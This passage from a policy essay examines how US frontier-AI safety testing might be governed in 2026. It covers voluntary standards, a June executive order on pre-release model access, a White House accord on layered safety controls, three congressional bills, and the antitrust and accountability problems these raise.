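Most standards are voluntary and gain force when ignoring them has consequences. A customer can refuse to buy a product without a certificate, and a funder can require a test, as DARPA did. The EU's presumption of conformity creates a milder consequence. A company may ignore a listed standard, but it must then show in some other way that it complies with the law.

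Courts can also add force to a widely used standard by treating it as evidence of what a careful company would have done. A company that ignored the standard could then find it harder to defend itself after an accident. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposed framework for testing models before release, regards liability for severe harm as the source of consequences for breaching the framework's other duties. But the proposal states liability only as a general principle, and someone would still have to turn it into a workable rule.

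Companies have more reason to fight over a standard once it has force. A private association publishes the US National Electrical Code, which many states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 its members voted on whether to approve plastic conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed 394 to 390. A plastics manufacturer sued one of the steel companies, and in 1988 the Supreme Court rejected the steel company's claim that it was immune from antitrust law. The association's rules had allowed the recruits to vote, but that was not enough to make the process fair.

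### The American order, accord and bills

The United States is trying several arrangements at once. By early December 2026, it had an executive order, an agreement between the White House and six companies, and three major proposals in Congress.

#### The June executive order

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. EY, a consulting firm, notes that CAISI had already reached voluntary access agreements with several developers on May 5. According to Fortune (2026), Trump had cancelled a signing event in May because he disliked an earlier version of the order, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

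The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the system works as licensing in practice. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. After this, developers may reasonably treat a voluntary review as mandatory.

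Two cases in one summer do not prove that every developer now needs permission, and companies may have their own reasons to cooperate. A formal licence would at least have a legal basis and criteria that a company could challenge. Under the framework, federal officials choose what to test, and outsiders who disagree with their choices have little basis for challenging them. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) that the administration was withholding information about the framework.

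#### The White House accord

On September 16, a coalition of advocacy groups that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged the Senate to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. The coalition also wanted mandatory independent audits, because companies decide how much to disclose when transparency is voluntary.

Two weeks later, the White House took a different course. As reported by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump on September 29. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

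1. controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes problems

The accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, contrasts Amodei, who called it "a start", with Trump's AI adviser David Sacks, who said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

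The four layers address who checks a company more than what they check for. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so the companies being tested would have a large say in choosing the measures. A company's auditors and board committee could object to its choices, but the accord gives users and independent researchers no comparable role.

The White House has since added some pressure for the third layer. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that its SI Force has set a December 31 deadline for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors. If developers choose and pay those auditors themselves, the auditors will have the same incentive that produced false readings in Gujarat.

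#### Three proposals in Congress

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three. *Congress moves at tech pace* traces it to the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the part on frontier AI as a separate bill on July 23, with four cosponsors from both parties. Trahan has since revised it. Senator Adam Schiff has introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act.

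All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None has passed, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | Who would choose the measures | Who could contest them |
|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Federal officials | Mainly developers, in private discussions |
| White House accord | The companies, at their regular meetings | Each company's auditors and board committee |
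| FRONTIER Act | The new regulator would set up evaluations, but the bill sets no binding federal safety standards | Developers, through the courts; states, through stricter laws |
| MONITOR Act | The regulator, whose approval a developer would need before release | A developer could challenge a refusal in court; states could pass stricter laws |
| SAFE AI Act | The regulator, with government evaluators inside companies | Developers, under the due process its sponsors promise; states, through stricter laws |

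The entries on courts reflect how US administrative law usually works. A company can ask a judge whether an agency acted arbitrarily. Members of the public can normally comment on a proposed rule, but suing is harder because they must show that the decision injured them. People who may suffer from a badly chosen safety test would therefore be less able to challenge it than the developer taking it, unless Congress gave them a specific right to do so.

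The SAFE AI proposal goes furthest in holding companies accountable for results. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Developers would also be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

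The same proposal would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, so the choice of measure would be decisive. In 2026, OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling much faster, but capability indices showed no similar acceleration. A regulator using loss might have ordered the company to slow down, while one using an index might have found nothing unusual. The company and people worried about rapid progress would have equally strong reasons to argue for the index and for loss, respectively.

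Developers are also trying to shape the law. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. Companies have a right to propose laws, and their technical advice can improve them. But safety advocates could object to this draft only after it leaked, and Anthropic then promised to rewrite the wording that would have overridden state laws.

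#### Who would do the testing?

A regulator also needs people who can run the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that a required pre-release review can only be as effective as CAISI's capacity allows. The framework it examined relies on private assessors, most of whom would have to start from scratch. Because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing might be faster and more independent.

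The workload partly supports that idea. In 2025, 11 major developers announced 139 models, or about 13 each. At that rate, five developers would announce about 63 models a year. If each review took 30 days, about five would be under way at any time. Many of those models would be too small to need a full review. The government might still struggle to find enough experts, because it would be competing with the companies for them.

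### Can a standard keep up?

Models passed human performance on the SuperGLUE language benchmark within 18 months of its release. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take that long to start. If Congress had written SuperGLUE into a law with the same delay on the day of the benchmark's release, the test would have taken effect just as it stopped being useful.

Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which supports the FRONTIER Act, warns against writing "perfect rules" and freezing them in place, according to Capitol Releases. He favours a competitive market of independent verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes. Verifiers could replace an old test faster than a legislature could. But if developers can choose their verifier, a verifier may attract more customers by using an easier test. Some severe harms may also be too rare, or too hard to trace to one model, to show which verifiers are careless.

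A law can avoid some of this by setting the procedure and leaving the test questions to a technical body. The law might require the body to review each test every six months and explain its decision to keep or replace the test. DARPA's programme stayed useful partly because its tasks changed.

This would also reduce the risk of narrowing research. Every developer could report its settings and margins of error in the same way without running the same benchmark. When regulators need a common test, they could use it to check for a danger and leave research funders free to support approaches that score badly at first. Developers would still train for any test they had to pass to release a product, so a mandatory test would need a more varied set of hidden tasks than an optional one.

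### When rivals agree

Competition law limits how far companies can cooperate on standards. US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, almost automatically, but usually weigh the benefits and harms of a technical standard.

Companies can agree on how to count attempts on a coding test and still build what they like. An agreement to stop training at a certain pretraining loss would limit their products and carry a much greater legal risk. Even a narrow technical standard can be unlawful if companies use it to shut out a rival, as the steel makers did.

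On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement through their public support for slowing AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). A central question will be whether there was an agreement, since rivals can reach the same view and state it publicly without promising each other anything. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

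Eleven days after the suit, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the White House accord and agreed to meet regularly about standards. A president's approval does not by itself exempt such meetings from antitrust law. The companies would face less legal risk if they discussed how to test for dangerous abilities and did not discuss release dates, prices or training plans.

An antitrust exemption from Congress would give companies more certainty, but it could protect a standard designed to keep out smaller competitors. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption and welcomed guidance from regulators. If the government set a limit itself, after hearing from companies and their critics, the companies could obey it without agreeing among themselves.

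### Who checks the government?

A government can misuse a measure too. On the day of the accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which implied that AI systems had become more capable, although none had. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan also calls for evaluations to ensure that frontier AI protects free speech and "American values". A later administration could define those values differently without any new evidence about the models.

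A public evaluator's aims can change even when its reputation rests on science. The US Food and Drug Administration is supposed to judge whether medicines are safe and effective, but research cited by Abdu and Jacobs found that it had also begun to consider whether its decisions helped or hindered innovation. A regulator in the Commerce Department would face the same temptation, since the department promotes American industry.

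These risks are a reason to limit what officials can do in secret, but they don't show that companies would choose better. A company also has political and commercial interests, and voters can't remove its executives. Congress could require the regulator to publish its measures and its reasons for each decision, and let courts review them. The regulator could keep test questions that are still in use confidential and show them to a judge in private if a developer challenged a result.

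NIST's face recognition study shows how much an agency can disclose. The agency published about 1,200 pages of additional technical analysis, which described specific problems in different companies' systems. Researchers and companies could use that material to dispute the agency's findings. By contrast, the administration has refused to release information about its framework for testing frontier models.
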